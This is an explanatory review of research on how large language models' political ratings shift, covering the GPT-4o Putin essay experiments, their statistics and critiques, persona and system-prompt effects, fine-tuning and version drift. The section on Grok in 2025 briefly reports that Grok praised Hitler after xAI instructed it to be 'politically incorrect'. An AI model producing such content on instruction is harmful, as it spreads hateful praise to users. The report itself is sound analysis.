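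GPT-4o's verbal ratings did not always match its numerical ones. It might describe Putin as "slightly to somewhat bad", which is 2.5 on the scale, and then give him 3.5. The researchers' preregistered plan had no rule for this, so they decided afterwards to score the words and the numbers separately and use the average for the main results. Where the words were ambiguous, they used the number. The choice of scoring method rarely made much difference, but one exception is described below.

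Study 2 had 900 runs, 150 in each of six conditions. Three conditions repeated Study 1, and the other three replaced the free choice with an order. In the positive version, the researchers told the model it "must" write a pro-Putin essay and ended the prompt with "I insist you write a positive essay about Putin." The negative and control versions had the same form.

In their pilot studies, the researchers had noticed that ChatGPT could rate Putin lower on one account than on another on the same day, regardless of the essay. They guessed that OpenAI was serving different versions of the model or its instructions to different accounts. If they had collected all the negative essays from an account where ratings ran low, the difference between accounts would have looked like an effect of the essay. They therefore ran the conditions in sets, each containing one run of every condition from the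 same account on the same day.

### The results in standard units

The researchers combined the four ratings by rescaling each to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, averaging them, and rescaling the result in the same way. A score of 0 is the average of all the runs in that study, and a score of 1 is one standard deviation above it. Here are the means, with the standard deviation within each condition in brackets.

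| Essay | Study 1, free choice | Study 2, ordered | Study 2, free choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 1.035 (0.447) | 0.846 (0.407) | 1.241 (0.397) |
| Normal distribution | −0.002 (0.509) | −0.100 (0.528) | 0.005 (0.497) |
| Negative | −1.033 (0.632) | −0.913 (0.654) | −1.081 (0.678) |

These figures come from the January 2025 preprint. Lehr and colleagues changed "cognitive consistency" in the title to "cognitive dissonance" for the version published later that year in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Harvard University, where two of the researchers work, reported the same shifts for the published version.

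The essays clearly moved the ratings. GPT-4o rated Putin higher after praising him and lower after criticising him, even though the researchers had told it to ignore the essay. The usual way to express the size of such a difference is Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two means by the typical spread within the groups:

d = (mean of group 1 − mean of group 2) / pooled standard deviation

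When the groups are the same size, the pooled standard deviation is the square root of the average of the two variances. For the positive essay under free choice, the difference from the control group is 1.241 − 0.005 = 1.236. The variances are 0.397² = 0.158 and 0.497² = 0.247. Their average is 0.202, so the pooled standard deviation is 0.450. This makes d 1.236 / 0.450, or 2.75, which agrees with the 2.748 in the preprint.

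Psychologists conventionally call a d of 0.8 large. In the free-choice condition, GPT-4o's ratings of Putin after writing positive and negative essays differed by a d of 4.18. Lehr and colleagues describe effects of this size as enormous and note that experiments on people don't produce them.

### Why d is so large

The comparison with people doesn't work, because the spread in the denominator measures something different. In an experiment on people, it mostly reflects disagreement between participants, some of whom admire Putin while others loathe him. In this experiment it is mostly repeat noise, the variation in one model's answers to the same prompt. Asking GPT-4o 150 times is more like asking one person 150 times, with no memory of her earlier answers, than like asking 150 people.

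On the question about overall leadership, the average rating was 3.83 in the free-choice control group and 4.55 after a freely chosen positive essay, a difference of 0.72 points. The pooled standard deviation was 0.48 points, so d is 1.5. If the task raised people's ratings by the same 0.72 points, but their ratings had a standard deviation of 1.8, d would be 0.4, which most psychologists would call small to medium.

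The pilot studies contain some extreme cases. In one, GPT-4o rated how good or bad Putin is for Russia. Under orders, the average ratings after positive and negative essays were 2.4 points apart (d = 5.9). Under free choice, they were 2.9 points apart (d = 18.8). The gap grew by about a fifth while d more than tripled, because the free-choice answers were almost all the same. Lehr and colleagues note that the low spread partly explains this. In a pilot on the Egyptian president, Abdel Fattah El-Sisi, every free-choice run gave him 5 after a positive essay and 4 after the control essay. This one-point difference has no d, because calculating d means dividing by the spread, which was zero.

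A larger gap can come with a smaller d. In a pilot on Putin's leadership style, the gap between positive and negative essays rose from 2.90 points under orders to 3.03 under free choice, but d fell from 8.9 to 8.5.

Uniform answers are common with these models. *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model* describes survey questions to which nearly all GPT runs gave the same answer. For a third of those questions, the runs no longer agreed when the order of the options was reversed, so a tiny spread doesn't mean that an answer is robust. Temperature also affects the spread. In the invented example from the first section, the standard deviation was 0.73 at a temperature of 0.5 and 1.56 at a temperature of 2, so a one-point shift would have a d of 1.4 at the lower temperature and 0.6 at the higher one.

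Cohen's d is still useful for planning how many runs a researcher needs to detect a shift. But it is a poor measure of how far a model's evaluation has moved, and raw scale points are better for that.

### The shift in scale points

These are the Study 2 averages for each question, from 1 to 7.

| Question | Ordered, negative | Ordered, control | Ordered, positive | Free, negative | Free, control | Free, positive |
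|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall leadership | 3.24 | 3.72 | 4.22 | 3.10 | 3.83 | 4.55 |
| Good or bad for Russia | 2.28 | 2.84 | 3.82 | 2.29 | 2.85 | 4.37 |
| Economic policies | 4.19 | 4.33 | 5.13 | 3.92 | 4.35 | 5.18 |
| Vision | 4.48 | 5.11 | 5.19 | 4.50 | 5.18 | 5.27 |

Across the four questions, writing an assigned positive essay raised GPT-4o's rating of Putin by an average of 0.59 points, and writing an assigned negative one lowered it by 0.45. When GPT-4o could choose which essay to write, the shifts were 0.79 and 0.60 points. On some questions, they were large enough to change the overall judgment. After a freely chosen negative essay, GPT-4o rated Putin a slightly bad leader on average, and after a positive one, it rated him about halfway between neutral and slightly good. But its ratings did not become strongly favorable or strongly unfavorable, and the positive essays barely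 changed its ratings on vision.

Harvard's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* (2025) gives larger differences of 1.5 points for leadership and two points for Russia. These figures are correct, but they compare ratings after positive essays with ratings after negative ones, rather than with the control group, and only when GPT-4o could choose which essay to write (4.55 − 3.10 and 4.37 − 2.29). A reader might take them for the effect of choosing, but the same gaps were 1.0 and 1.5 points when GPT-4o was told which essay to write.

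### What free choice added

Lehr and colleagues did not expect choice to matter. If a model predicts text from the text before it, praise of Putin in the context should make further praise more likely. They called this a context window effect and reasoned that it should be the same whether the model chose which essay to write or was told which to write. In *ChatGPT mimics human cognitive dissonance in psychological experiments, study finds*, Dolan (2025) reports that Lehr said they almost left the comparison out because it seemed so far-fetched.

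Isolating the effect of choice means subtracting the control group in each case. For the positive essay:

- free choice: 1.241 − 0.005 = 1.236
- ordered: 0.846 − (−0.100) = 0.946
- difference: 0.290

After the negative essay, ratings fell by 1.086 standard units with choice and 0.813 without it, a difference of 0.273. Choice therefore added about 0.29 standard units to the rise after the positive essay and 0.27 to the fall after the negative one. The standard errors, which estimate how much these differences would vary if the researchers repeated the study, are 0.075 and 0.097, so chance is unlikely to explain either difference.

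The control group also scored higher under free choice than under orders, by 0.105, although both versions of the control prompt were about the bell curve. Lehr and colleagues subtract this difference, assuming that free choice raises all ratings by that amount. The subtraction shrinks the effect of choice for positive essays from 0.395 to 0.290 and enlarges it for negative ones from 0.168 to 0.273. The assumption may be right, but the difference is less than twice its standard error (about 0.06), and there is no obvious reason why insisting on an essay about statistics would lower Putin's ratings. Without the subtraction, the evidence for an effect in negative essays is weak. The effect is statistically significant by the usual standard when the researchers score the model's words (P = 0.015), but narrowly misses that standard when they score its numbers (P = 0.069).

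The total effect of choice doesn't depend on the control group. The gap between positive and negative essays was 1.759 units when the model had no choice and 2.322 under free choice, so choice added 0.563, about six times its standard error of 0.09. About three quarters of the free-choice gap was therefore there without any choice. In scale points, choice added about 0.2 to the average effect of a positive essay and 0.15 to that of a negative one.

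The four questions differ a lot in how much choice mattered.

| Question | Control rating, free choice | Extra rise after a positive essay | Extra fall after a negative essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall leadership | 3.83 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Good or bad for Russia | 2.85 | 0.54 | 0.01 |
| Economic policies | 4.35 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| Vision | 5.18 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

One pattern favours the dissonance reading. In people, choice should matter most when the essay contradicts what the writer already thinks. In the control runs, GPT-4o rated Putin as bad for Russia, and choice amplified only the effect of the positive essay. It rated his economic policies slightly above neutral, and choice amplified only the effect of the negative essay. It rated his leadership close to neutral, and choice amplified the effects of both essays. The vision ratings do not fit this pattern. GPT-4o normally calls Putin visionary,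 so its rating should have fallen much further when it chose to criticise him than when it had no choice.

Another explanation is that the ratings may have had little room to move further. When GPT-4o was told to write a negative essay, its Russia rating was already down to 2.28, and when it was told to write a positive one, nearly all the economic ratings were close to 5. If GPT-4o rarely goes beyond those values, giving it a choice could have had little additional effect. Like the previous explanation, this one doesn't account for the result on vision. With only four questions, distinguishing between the two explanations would require new data.

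### What changed along with choice

The two prompts differ in more than whether they offer a choice. The free-choice version explains which essays the researchers lack, mentions both pro- and anti-Putin essays, and asks for a case that Putin is "either a good or a bad leader". The ordered version gives no reason, names one side, and is worded insistently. Any of these differences might have affected the ratings. The 900 runs give precise averages for six particular prompts, but they test the general effect of choice with only one pair of wordings per essay.

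GPT-4o also evidently wrote the side the researchers wanted every time it was given a choice. Lehr and colleagues had Claude 3.5, an Anthropic model, rate how positive each essay was from 1 to 7. The "freely chosen" positive essays averaged 6.41 with a standard deviation of 0.30, and one hostile essay among the 150 would have made the standard deviation larger than that. The experiments with humans depend on compliance too, which is why psychologists speak of an illusion of choice.

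The researchers used Claude's ratings mainly to check whether free choice had produced better essays, which might then have been more persuasive to the model that wrote them. Claude rated each essay on four measures, including clarity and how satisfying a like-minded reader would find it. Adding these measures to the analysis reduced the effect of choice only from 0.563 to 0.528. The negative essays written under free choice were also slightly less negative than the assigned ones, which would not explain a harsher rating. This is decent evidence that essay quality does not explain the effect, although the measures were crude. The researchers had wanted to ask directly about persuasiveness, but Claude refused to call pro-Putin essays persuasive. A cleaner test would use one fixed set of essays, paste each essay into a conversation after the free-choice prompt and into another after the assigned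 prompt, and check whether the ratings still differ.

In the 12 pilot studies, the effect of choice depended heavily on details. The essay had a large effect in all 12, but by the researchers' summary, the effect of choice was significant in seven, a trend in two, and inconclusive in three. Two of those three used a question about Putin's leadership style, which the researchers left out of the main studies, and the third was about the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping. When the researchers added a step in which GPT-4o agreed that it had, or had not, chosen its essay freely, the effect of choice appeared for Xi too. Harvard describes the tests on Xi and El-Sisi as replications, but in the preprint they were pilots with at most 20 runs per condition.

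The instruction to ignore the essay also came out of these pilots. The effect of choice was 0.87 units with the instruction and 0.26 without it, though each pilot has its own scale, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Lehr and colleagues then registered the version with the instruction and collected new data for Study 2, so the main result doesn't come from picking a pilot that showed a large effect by chance. But they chose the procedure partly because it brought out the effect, which in their words needed "some experimental finesse to elicit".

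The most informative pilot was the last, which used OpenAI's API instead of the website. It had two versions of the no-choice prompt: one gave GPT-4o the usual order, and the other told it that the researchers had randomly assigned it a side. Free choice added 0.91 units to the gap between positive and negative essays when compared with the order, and 0.52 when compared with random assignment. Some effect therefore remained without the order's insistence, which counts in the researchers' favour, but it was considerably smaller. The difference between the two figures, 0.39, has a standard error of about 0.21, so a bigger sample could confirm it or make it disappear.

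That pilot also had no usable "before" rating, because GPT-4o refused to rate Putin's leadership in all 20 runs after being told to write an essay on the bell curve. It rarely refused on the website, and the researchers suspected that hidden instructions there made it more willing to answer.

### The objection

Cummins, Elson and Hussey responded in the same journal in August 2025 with *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*. Lehr and colleagues had concluded that GPT-4o has "some functional analog to the human sense of self", reasoning that an effect of choice implies someone who chooses. Cummins and colleagues make two separate arguments against this conclusion.

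Cummins and colleagues first argue that the effect isn't cognitive. Lehr and colleagues had treated context as a rival explanation and argued that the effect of choice went beyond it. Cummins and colleagues answer that no effect of a prompt could go beyond context, because everything a model writes depends on its context window. They say that claims about a self belong to a different level of explanation and need their own evidence. They add that small, apparently arbitrary changes to a prompt can dramatically change a model's answers, and that changing an order into a choice may be one more example.

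The point about levels is right, but the experiment can still test the narrower idea Lehr and colleagues had in mind, that praise in the context leads to more praise. The effect of choice counts against this idea as a full explanation. If anything, the idea predicts the opposite result, because the ordered prompt asks for a favourable essay three times while the free-choice prompt mentions both sides.

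The point about arbitrary changes is stronger, and later work supports it. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) gave 82 models two logically equivalent descriptions of a voting problem. The models chose the second option 4.3 percent of the time with one description and 68.8 percent with the other. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) is closer to the Putin prompts, because it compares permission with instruction. In two games, models followed a pre-filled choice more when the wording resembled an instruction than when it resembled permission. In the Putin experiment, the larger effect came with permission, but the tasks are too different for this reversal to mean much. The games do show that switching between permission and instruction can change a model's answers when there is no essay and no attitude to defend.

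The second argument is that there is no dissonance. If the model were reconciling its opinion with its own behaviour, it would treat an essay it wrote differently from one it was given. Cummins and colleagues argue that it doesn't, since all the text in the context influences the output, whoever wrote it. They repeated Study 1 three times, with GPT-4o writing the essay in some conversations and the user supplying it in others. The first version used the chat website and the second used the API. In the third, the researchers put the whole exchange into a single block of text, with labels showing which parts came from the user and the model. In all three versions, the ratings moved in the direction of the essay, regardless of whether the model or the user supplied it.

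This is good evidence that the essay can shift the model's ratings even when the model didn't write it. Lehr and colleagues had already partly conceded this. They wrote that a large shift when the model is ordered to write the essay is not typical of people and might be a context window effect. That shift makes up about three quarters of the total.

But finding an effect for both the model's essays and the user's doesn't show that authorship makes no difference. The model's own essays could still move its ratings further, and that difference is the relevant evidence on whether the model has a self. Models have the information to tell the two apart, because chat systems mark which turns belong to the user and which to the model. The larger gap is that Cummins and colleagues did not vary choice, so their findings, even if all true, would leave the extra 0.563 units unexplained.

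### The reply, and a test of choice

In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) likewise separate the claim that GPT-4o's ratings shift after it writes an essay from the claim that they shift more when it has an apparent choice. They reject the charge that they treated the model as human, since they had described mimicry and denied sentience. They also offer new data that they say invalidate the critics' claim about the evidence. Evidence that a model's own essay shifts its ratings more than someone else's would answer the critics on authorship, but it would not show what about the free-choice prompt changes the ratings.

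Someone who reads an essay praising Putin will assume that the writer likes him, but less so if a teacher assigned the essay. A model trained on human writing could have learned the same pattern, that people who choose to praise a leader tend to keep speaking well of him, while people ordered to praise him often don't. In a conversation where the assistant wrote the essay, this pattern would produce a shift in ratings if the essay was ordered and a larger shift if it was freely chosen. This explanation requires no arbitrary quirk, and no self beyond a character in a transcript, which is much how Shanahan and colleagues describe the helpful assistant.

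An experiment could separate these explanations by keeping the essays fixed while varying whether each is attributed to the assistant or to a student, and whether that writer is said to have chosen the side. The model would then give its own rating of Putin. If choice mattered only when the assistant was the writer, that would support some form of self-reference. If it mattered just as much for the student, the model would be discounting forced praise from anyone. If the effect appeared with some wordings of the prompts but not others, that would favour Cummins and colleagues' explanation.

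### Other tests of dissonance in models

Lehr told Dolan that it was an open question how consistently the effect would replicate and whether other models would show it. Cummins and colleagues replicated the essay's effect in GPT-4o. Two other papers on dissonance in language models study how a model handles conflicting statements, so neither can show whether choosing to write an essay changes a rating. *AI Through the Human Lens* (2025) gave five models, including GPT-4o, contradictory or changing prompts and looked for hedging, over-justification and sudden shifts of position. Lerman (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, confronted four models with evidence that conflicted with their answers on 12 health-science claims. Some models changed their answers much more easily than others, but none changed them much on claims that were clearly false.

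Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) came closer to the human experiments in *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, though they aimed to turn psychological theories into working programs. They used Gemma 2, an open Google model, to play simulated people with their own personalities and memories, and put these characters through three classic experiments. In one, the participant turns pegs on a board for half an hour and then, for a small payment, has to tell the next participant that the task was enjoyable.

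Before acting, each character worked through a series of questions that depended on the theory. The version based on Festinger's theory listed the character's attitudes, beliefs and behaviour, looked for conflicts between them, and picked a way to resolve any that mattered. The version based on Elliot Aronson's looked only for conflicts that threatened the character's sense of being moral or competent. In the third, based on Daryl Bem's, the character inferred its attitude from its own behaviour, with no conflict involved.

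All three versions reproduced the shifts that psychologists had found in people, so we can't tell from such a shift which process caused it. In Bem's theory, people infer their attitudes from their own behaviour, much as an outsider would. This is especially relevant to GPT-4o, because a model could do the same with a transcript, without discomfort or a drive to be consistent.

Matyas and colleagues also tested Gemma 2 playing the characters without any of these questions, and it showed no attitude change in any of the experiments. This result fits poorly with Lehr and colleagues' suggestion that dissonance may be embedded in human language and emerge in models that learn from it. It doesn't contradict the GPT-4o findings, since Gemma 2 is a different model and the peg-turning task leaves no 600-word essay in the context.

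Even the versions with a theory built in took a lot of manual adjustment. At first, every character waited in the same café before going to the laboratory. A busy public place clashed with some characters' personalities, so the simulation registered dissonance before the experiment had begun. The researchers fixed this by having each character come from a place that suited it. They consider such adjustments part of the method because the process reveals conditions missing from the original theories. But results that depend on this much tuning are weak evidence that language models show dissonance on their own.

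## Changes to the conversation and changes to the model

An essay about Putin can change GPT-4o's rating of him only in a conversation that contains the essay. Other changes affect many more conversations. The company that runs a chatbot can put standing instructions, called a system prompt, before every user's first message. Developers can also train a model further, which changes its parameters (also called weights), or replace it with a new version. Any of these can raise or lower a rating, so a researcher who sees a rating change has to work out which one caused it.

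| What changed | How long it lasts | Who is exposed | Comparison that detects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the conversation | Until the conversation ends, unless a memory feature stores it | One user | Fresh conversations with and without the text |
| System prompt | Until the company edits it | Everyone who uses that product | The same model under the old and new prompts |
| Further training | As long as anyone runs the new weights | Everyone who uses those weights, in any product | The model before and after, plus a copy trained on irrelevant text |
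| New version | Until the next replacement | Everyone the company moves to it | The same questions to both versions, while both are available |

### Playing a character

Adding a few words to a prompt can shift a model's political answers considerably. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) gave seven open models 200,000 personas, or short descriptions of a character to play, such as a Sri Lankan athletics coach. Each model answered the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test in character. The test gives two scores from −10 to 10, one from economic left to right and one from libertarian to authoritarian. The researchers then added "right-authoritarian" or "left-libertarian" to every persona and repeated the test. These are the average shifts for four of the models. The number at the end of each model's name is its parameter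 count in billions.

| Model | Right-authoritarian label: economic | Right-authoritarian label: social | Left-libertarian label: economic | Left-libertarian label: social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.59 | +1.36 | +2.83 | −0.40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +4.52 | +3.71 | −0.74 | −0.95 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +4.67 | +7.18 | −1.02 | −1.90 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +5.55 | +6.88 | −1.77 | −2.35 |

The right-authoritarian label moved all seven models in the intended direction. The left-libertarian label had smaller effects on the large models, probably in part because most of their answers were already on that side. It also moved three of the four small models to the economic right, so a small model may not follow the label correctly.

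A shift of 7 points on a 20-point scale is very large, but it is a difference between the answers of two characters. Llama-3.1-70B's answers as the default assistant may not have changed at all. Testing this would require having the model play the character for a while and then answer as the default assistant in the same conversation.

Role play that doesn't push in one political direction seems to shift answers much less. *PoliticsBench* (2026) put eight models through four-stage role-play scenarios and scored their answers from −100 (most conservative) to 100 (most liberal). Scores shifted by an average of 0.61 points between the first and last stages, and no model's score moved more than 8.5 points.

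AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026) reports that Grok-4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, changed its stance on more than a quarter of political questions after processing 80,000 words of conservative philosophy. The article says Grok-4 was "trained" on this text, which is misleading because the article is about text that accumulates in the context. If xAI had trained Grok-4 on those 80,000 words, the change could have reached every user. Because the text was only in the context, starting a new conversation would have removed the change.

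Memory features make it harder to tell a change to the conversation from a change to the model. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) entered typically Republican or Democratic opinions into ChatGPT's memory and custom instructions, then asked eight questions on other topics. ChatGPT adapted its answers to the politics it inferred. Asking the same question from an account with no history would show whether a different answer came from stored information or from a change to the model.

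### Grok's instructions in 2025

System prompts are usually secret, but xAI publishes Grok's. In 2025 *The New York Times* used the old prompts to recreate earlier versions of the chatbot and asked each version 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago.

The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports that under the prompt of 16 May, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, because it lacked "neutral statistics". Under the prompt of 6 July, which included an instruction to be "politically incorrect", it answered that the left was associated with more violent incidents. By 11 July, its answers had moved to the right on more than half the questions, mostly those about government and the economy. This count is most informative when compared with the number of answers that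 moved left, because chance alone would move some answers in each direction.

The effects could be very short-lived. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported on 8 July that new instructions told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased. That week, Grok praised Hitler on X, and xAI withdrew the "politically incorrect" instruction. According to heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"*, the answers then swung sharply left before returning to the right within days. On 8 July, Grok said there were "potentially infinite" genders, and on 11 July it said there were two. On 15 July, xAI brought back an earlier prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers. Ratings of a politician collected from Grok across that fortnight would therefore have been produced under several sets of instructions.

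The two reports differ on social issues such as abortion. The Decoder reports that Grok still leaned left on them, while heise reports that it had moved further left. Both could be true, but only heise describes a change.

Replaying old prompts is useful because it can hold the model constant while the instructions vary. But xAI may have changed other things on X at the same time, so the recreated answers may not match what users saw. The *Times* also tested a version sold to businesses without these instructions, and it gave much more neutral answers. A system prompt therefore affects only the product that uses it, even when another product runs on the same model.

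When a company keeps its prompt secret, outsiders have to infer changes to it from the model's answers. *Don't Change My View* (2025) tests a method for doing this. In one trial, the researchers rewrote Grok 4's published prompt to favour a conservative Christian worldview, and the method appeared to detect the difference. But the trial compared only one pair of prompts, and the rewrite was deliberately slanted.

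### How much the prompt matters compared with the model

*Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (Bućan, Sočec and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4.3, with 12 ideological system prompts. The prompts covered four directions (economic left, economic right, libertarian and authoritarian) at three strengths. Each model answered 70 questions ten times under each prompt and ten times with no ideological prompt, for a total of 63,700 answers. The prompt accounted for 88 percent of the variance in economic scores and 93 percent in scores on social progress and tradition. Differences between models accounted for less than 3 percent of the variance in either.

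These percentages depend heavily on how extreme the prompts are. Suppose two models normally score 5 points above and 5 points below their average, so the variance between them is 5², or 25. If one prompt raises every score by 5 points and another lowers every score by 5, the prompts also contribute 25, and each source accounts for half the total. If the prompts move scores by 40 points instead, they contribute 1,600, and the models' share falls to 25 / 1,625, or 1.5 percent, even though the models differ by as much as before.

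Bućan and colleagues accept that the prompts' large share is partly built into their design. They also cite a study by Sakhawat and colleagues that kept the persona fixed and varied the questionnaire, in which the model accounted for more than 90 percent. Bućan and colleagues' own study does establish that current models rarely resist such instructions. Even when the prompt explicitly allowed refusals, the models refused only about 1 percent of the time.

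### Training on text that has nothing to do with politics

Fine-tuning means training an existing model on a further, usually much smaller, set of texts. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (Kamal, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested the natural assumption that political texts would shift a model's political answers and neutral texts would not. It used four small open models: Llama 3, Mistral, Falcon and Gemma.

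They chose four tasks (classification, conversation, question answering and summarisation) and found one political and one neutral dataset for each. They fine-tuned each model separately on each of the eight datasets, which gave nine versions of every model, including the original. They tested each version with ten prompt wordings under each of eight combinations of settings such as temperature. That would have made 2,880 tests, but some fine-tuned versions failed to answer some questions, which left 2,693.

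Fine-tuning shifted the scores, and whether the training text was political made no clear difference. Neutral datasets significantly changed the social score in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task, and political datasets did so in 13. Each type of dataset significantly changed the economic score in 11 of the 16.

Without the neutral datasets, the researchers would probably have attributed the change in scores to the political content of the training data. Anyone who fine-tunes a model on articles about a president and then finds a higher rating needs the same control, such as a copy trained on an equal amount of text about chemistry.

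Kamal and colleagues take the result as a reason to doubt the test, since people don't change their politics after reading mathematical formulas. Fine-tuning may have changed how the models answer multiple-choice questions, for example by making them more likely to agree. The 187 missing tests fit this explanation, because they show that some copies had become worse at answering in the required form.

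The study doesn't show that political training is harmless. It compared political text with neutral text, not left-wing text with right-wing text, so shifts in opposite directions would both have counted as changes. The researchers cite work in which others fine-tuned models to match a chosen ideology. The content may also have mattered in individual cases. On the classification task, for example, the evidence for a shift in Gemma's social score was far stronger after political training (P < 0.0001) than after neutral training (P = 0.04).

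### New versions, announced and unannounced

In an early study of stability over time, *Personality testing of large language models*, Bodroža, Dinić and Bojić (2024) gave seven models the same questionnaires twice, five days apart, with no updates in between. On three political questions, GPT-3.5 gave identical answers both times, while Gemini's and Mixtral's answers agreed no better than chance. For GPT-4o, the intraclass correlation (the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the questions rather than between the two occasions) was 0.75. But with only three questions, its 95 percent confidence interval ran from −0.70 to 0.99, so the estimate is almost uninformative. Although these models are long out of date, the problem remains that if a researcher tests an old version and a new version once each, a difference between them may be no larger than the difference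 between two tests of the same version.

Daily measurements make a change much easier to see. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) questioned five chatbot configurations twice a day for 30 days in September and October 2026, asking them to score the long-term effects of 40 actions by the Obama, Trump and Biden administrations from −5 to 5. On 27 September, Mistral moved his account to a new system. The most visible sign was a renamed menu option, but the average distance of Mistral's scores from zero fell from 3.20 to 2.50. Its average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, fell from 4.05 to 2.92 and was lower on every day after the switch than on any day before.

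Claude Opus 5 also changed. The scores it gave moved towards zero on five days between 15 and 21 September. At the highest effort setting, 14.3 percent of its scores on those days were exactly zero, compared with 2.5 percent on the other days before 22 September. The episode ended on 22 September, when Anthropic released Opus 5.5, although Vasilyev went on using Opus 5. Anthropic's published system prompt had not changed, and nobody outside the company knows the cause. Anthropic might have been serving different weights, sending requests to another system or adding instructions it doesn't publish, and it isn't possible to tell which from the answers alone.

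Even so, all five configurations ranked the administrations in the same order over the month, with Obama's first and Trump's second last. Except for Mistral, scores from the same configuration taken 25 days apart differed by about half a point on average, less than the typical gap between different companies' models on the same day.

An average can also hide a large change. Timoneda put the same scripted conversations about abortion to Grok 3 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 in July, and scored the answers from 0 (most restrictive) to 10 (most permissive). With refusals counted as 5, the average fell only from 5.10 to 4.72. But the new version had stopped agreeing with strongly liberal users. When Grok 3 took a position with these users, its answers averaged 9.2, whereas Grok 4.3's averages for the same users were between 3.9 and 4.7. Both versions gave conservative users conservative answers.

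Grok 3 is no longer available, so he could make this comparison only because he had saved the February conversations. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the same problem in election research, where scholars can't go back and find out what a chatbot would have told voters last month. It recommends asking a wide range of questions daily or weekly and keeping the answers.

Such monitoring has to separate changes in the model from changes in the world. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models*, did this by including questions whose answers should not depend on election news. If those answers change, the news is probably not the cause. Over four months in 2024, they found gradual drift and sudden jumps. Some jumps coincided with announced updates, and others had no known explanation.

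Some recent studies find that models have moved to the right. In *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time*, Aksoy, Weber and colleagues (2026) compared 4,000 answers from successive GPT versions and found that the newer versions were less left-leaning. Vasilyev cites *Changing Tunes*, a 36-week study by Nogueira and colleagues, which found a small rightward drift in ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, often when new versions were released.

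But trends across past versions do not reliably predict how the next one will behave. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* scores how evenly models treat politically opposed requests, where 100 percent is best. GPT-5 scored 65 percent, GPT-5.2 scored 43 and GPT-5.5 scored 57. Grok fell from 68 percent in version 4.1 Fast to 48 in version 4.3. Any report of a model's rating of a politician should therefore give the exact version and date.

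### Did its attitude change?

Suppose a model rates a leader on a scale from 1 to 7 in 100 fresh conversations, and the average is 3.4. In another 100, it first writes an essay praising her, and the average is 4.4. The researcher then asks for the rating in 100 more fresh conversations, with memory off, and the average is 3.4 again. A report that the essay changed the model's attitude could mean several things.

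The essay didn't change the model for everyone, because writing an essay doesn't alter the parameters. The final 100 runs also show no sign that the company happened to change the model or its instructions during the experiment, though they can't exclude a very small change. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.18, as in the example from the first section, the difference between two averages of 100 runs has a standard error of 1.18 × √(2/100), or 0.17. A company update that moved the rating by less than about 0.3 could easily go unnoticed.

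The last figure in the sequence 3.4, 4.4 and 3.4 came from a fresh conversation without the essay, so the data don't show that the model's attitude changed and then changed back, although it looks that way. Asking in a fresh conversation is less like questioning a person a week after she wrote an essay than like questioning an identical copy of her who never wrote it. To find out whether the effect fades, the researcher has to stay in the conversation with the essay, add several thousand words about something else, and ask again. Control conversations would include the same filler but no essay.

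The essay may instead have made the model's evaluation of the leader more favourable for the rest of that conversation. The data are equally consistent with a change in a single answer, perhaps because the essay request hinted at which rating the user wanted. More questions in the same conversation would help distinguish these explanations. If the model also chooses the leader over her rival and describes her record more warmly, the essay has affected more than one rating. Even then, a model playing the part of an admirer would give the same answers.

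The essay might also have supplied reasons for a higher score. If it listed the leader's economic successes, the model had those facts in its context when it gave the 4.4, but it may not have drawn on them when asked the question alone. The researcher could test this by giving the model the same facts as a plain list. A similar rise would suggest that the facts were enough and that writing the praise added little.

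Before the experiment, the model's parameters already made an average rating of 3.4 likely without the essay and 4.4 likely with it. If "attitude" means this whole pattern of responses, the experiment revealed part of the attitude without changing it. If it means the evaluation the model expresses at a particular moment, the attitude changed as soon as the essay was in the context. Both descriptions fit every rating, so more data can't settle which meaning is right, and a researcher has to choose one and state it. Under the first meaning, only further training or a new version can change the model's attitude, and even a new system prompt that reaches millions of users leaves it unchanged.

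## Noise between identical prompts

The averages of 3.4 and 4.4 in that example took 100 runs each because answers to identical prompts vary. Most of this noise comes from the random draw of each token. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most probable token, but the answers can still differ.

### Rounding, batches and near-ties

Computers store the numbers inside a model with a limited number of digits and round as they add, so the total can depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and then rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

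*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from Thinking Machines Lab, gives the fullest account of how this affects chatbots. A model scores each possible next token by adding up long lists of numbers, and the order of the additions depends on how busy the server is. The server groups requests that arrive together into a batch, because its chips work more efficiently that way. With a large batch, each core of a chip can compute whole sums, but with a small one some cores would sit idle, so the software may split a long sum between several cores and then combine the partial results. The same request can therefore produce slightly different token scores at busy and quiet times.

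A rounding difference changes the answer only if the top two tokens are nearly tied. If "3" scores slightly above "4", rounding can put "4" first, which raises the rating by one point. When a model reasons before it answers, one changed word early on can also change the rest of the reasoning.

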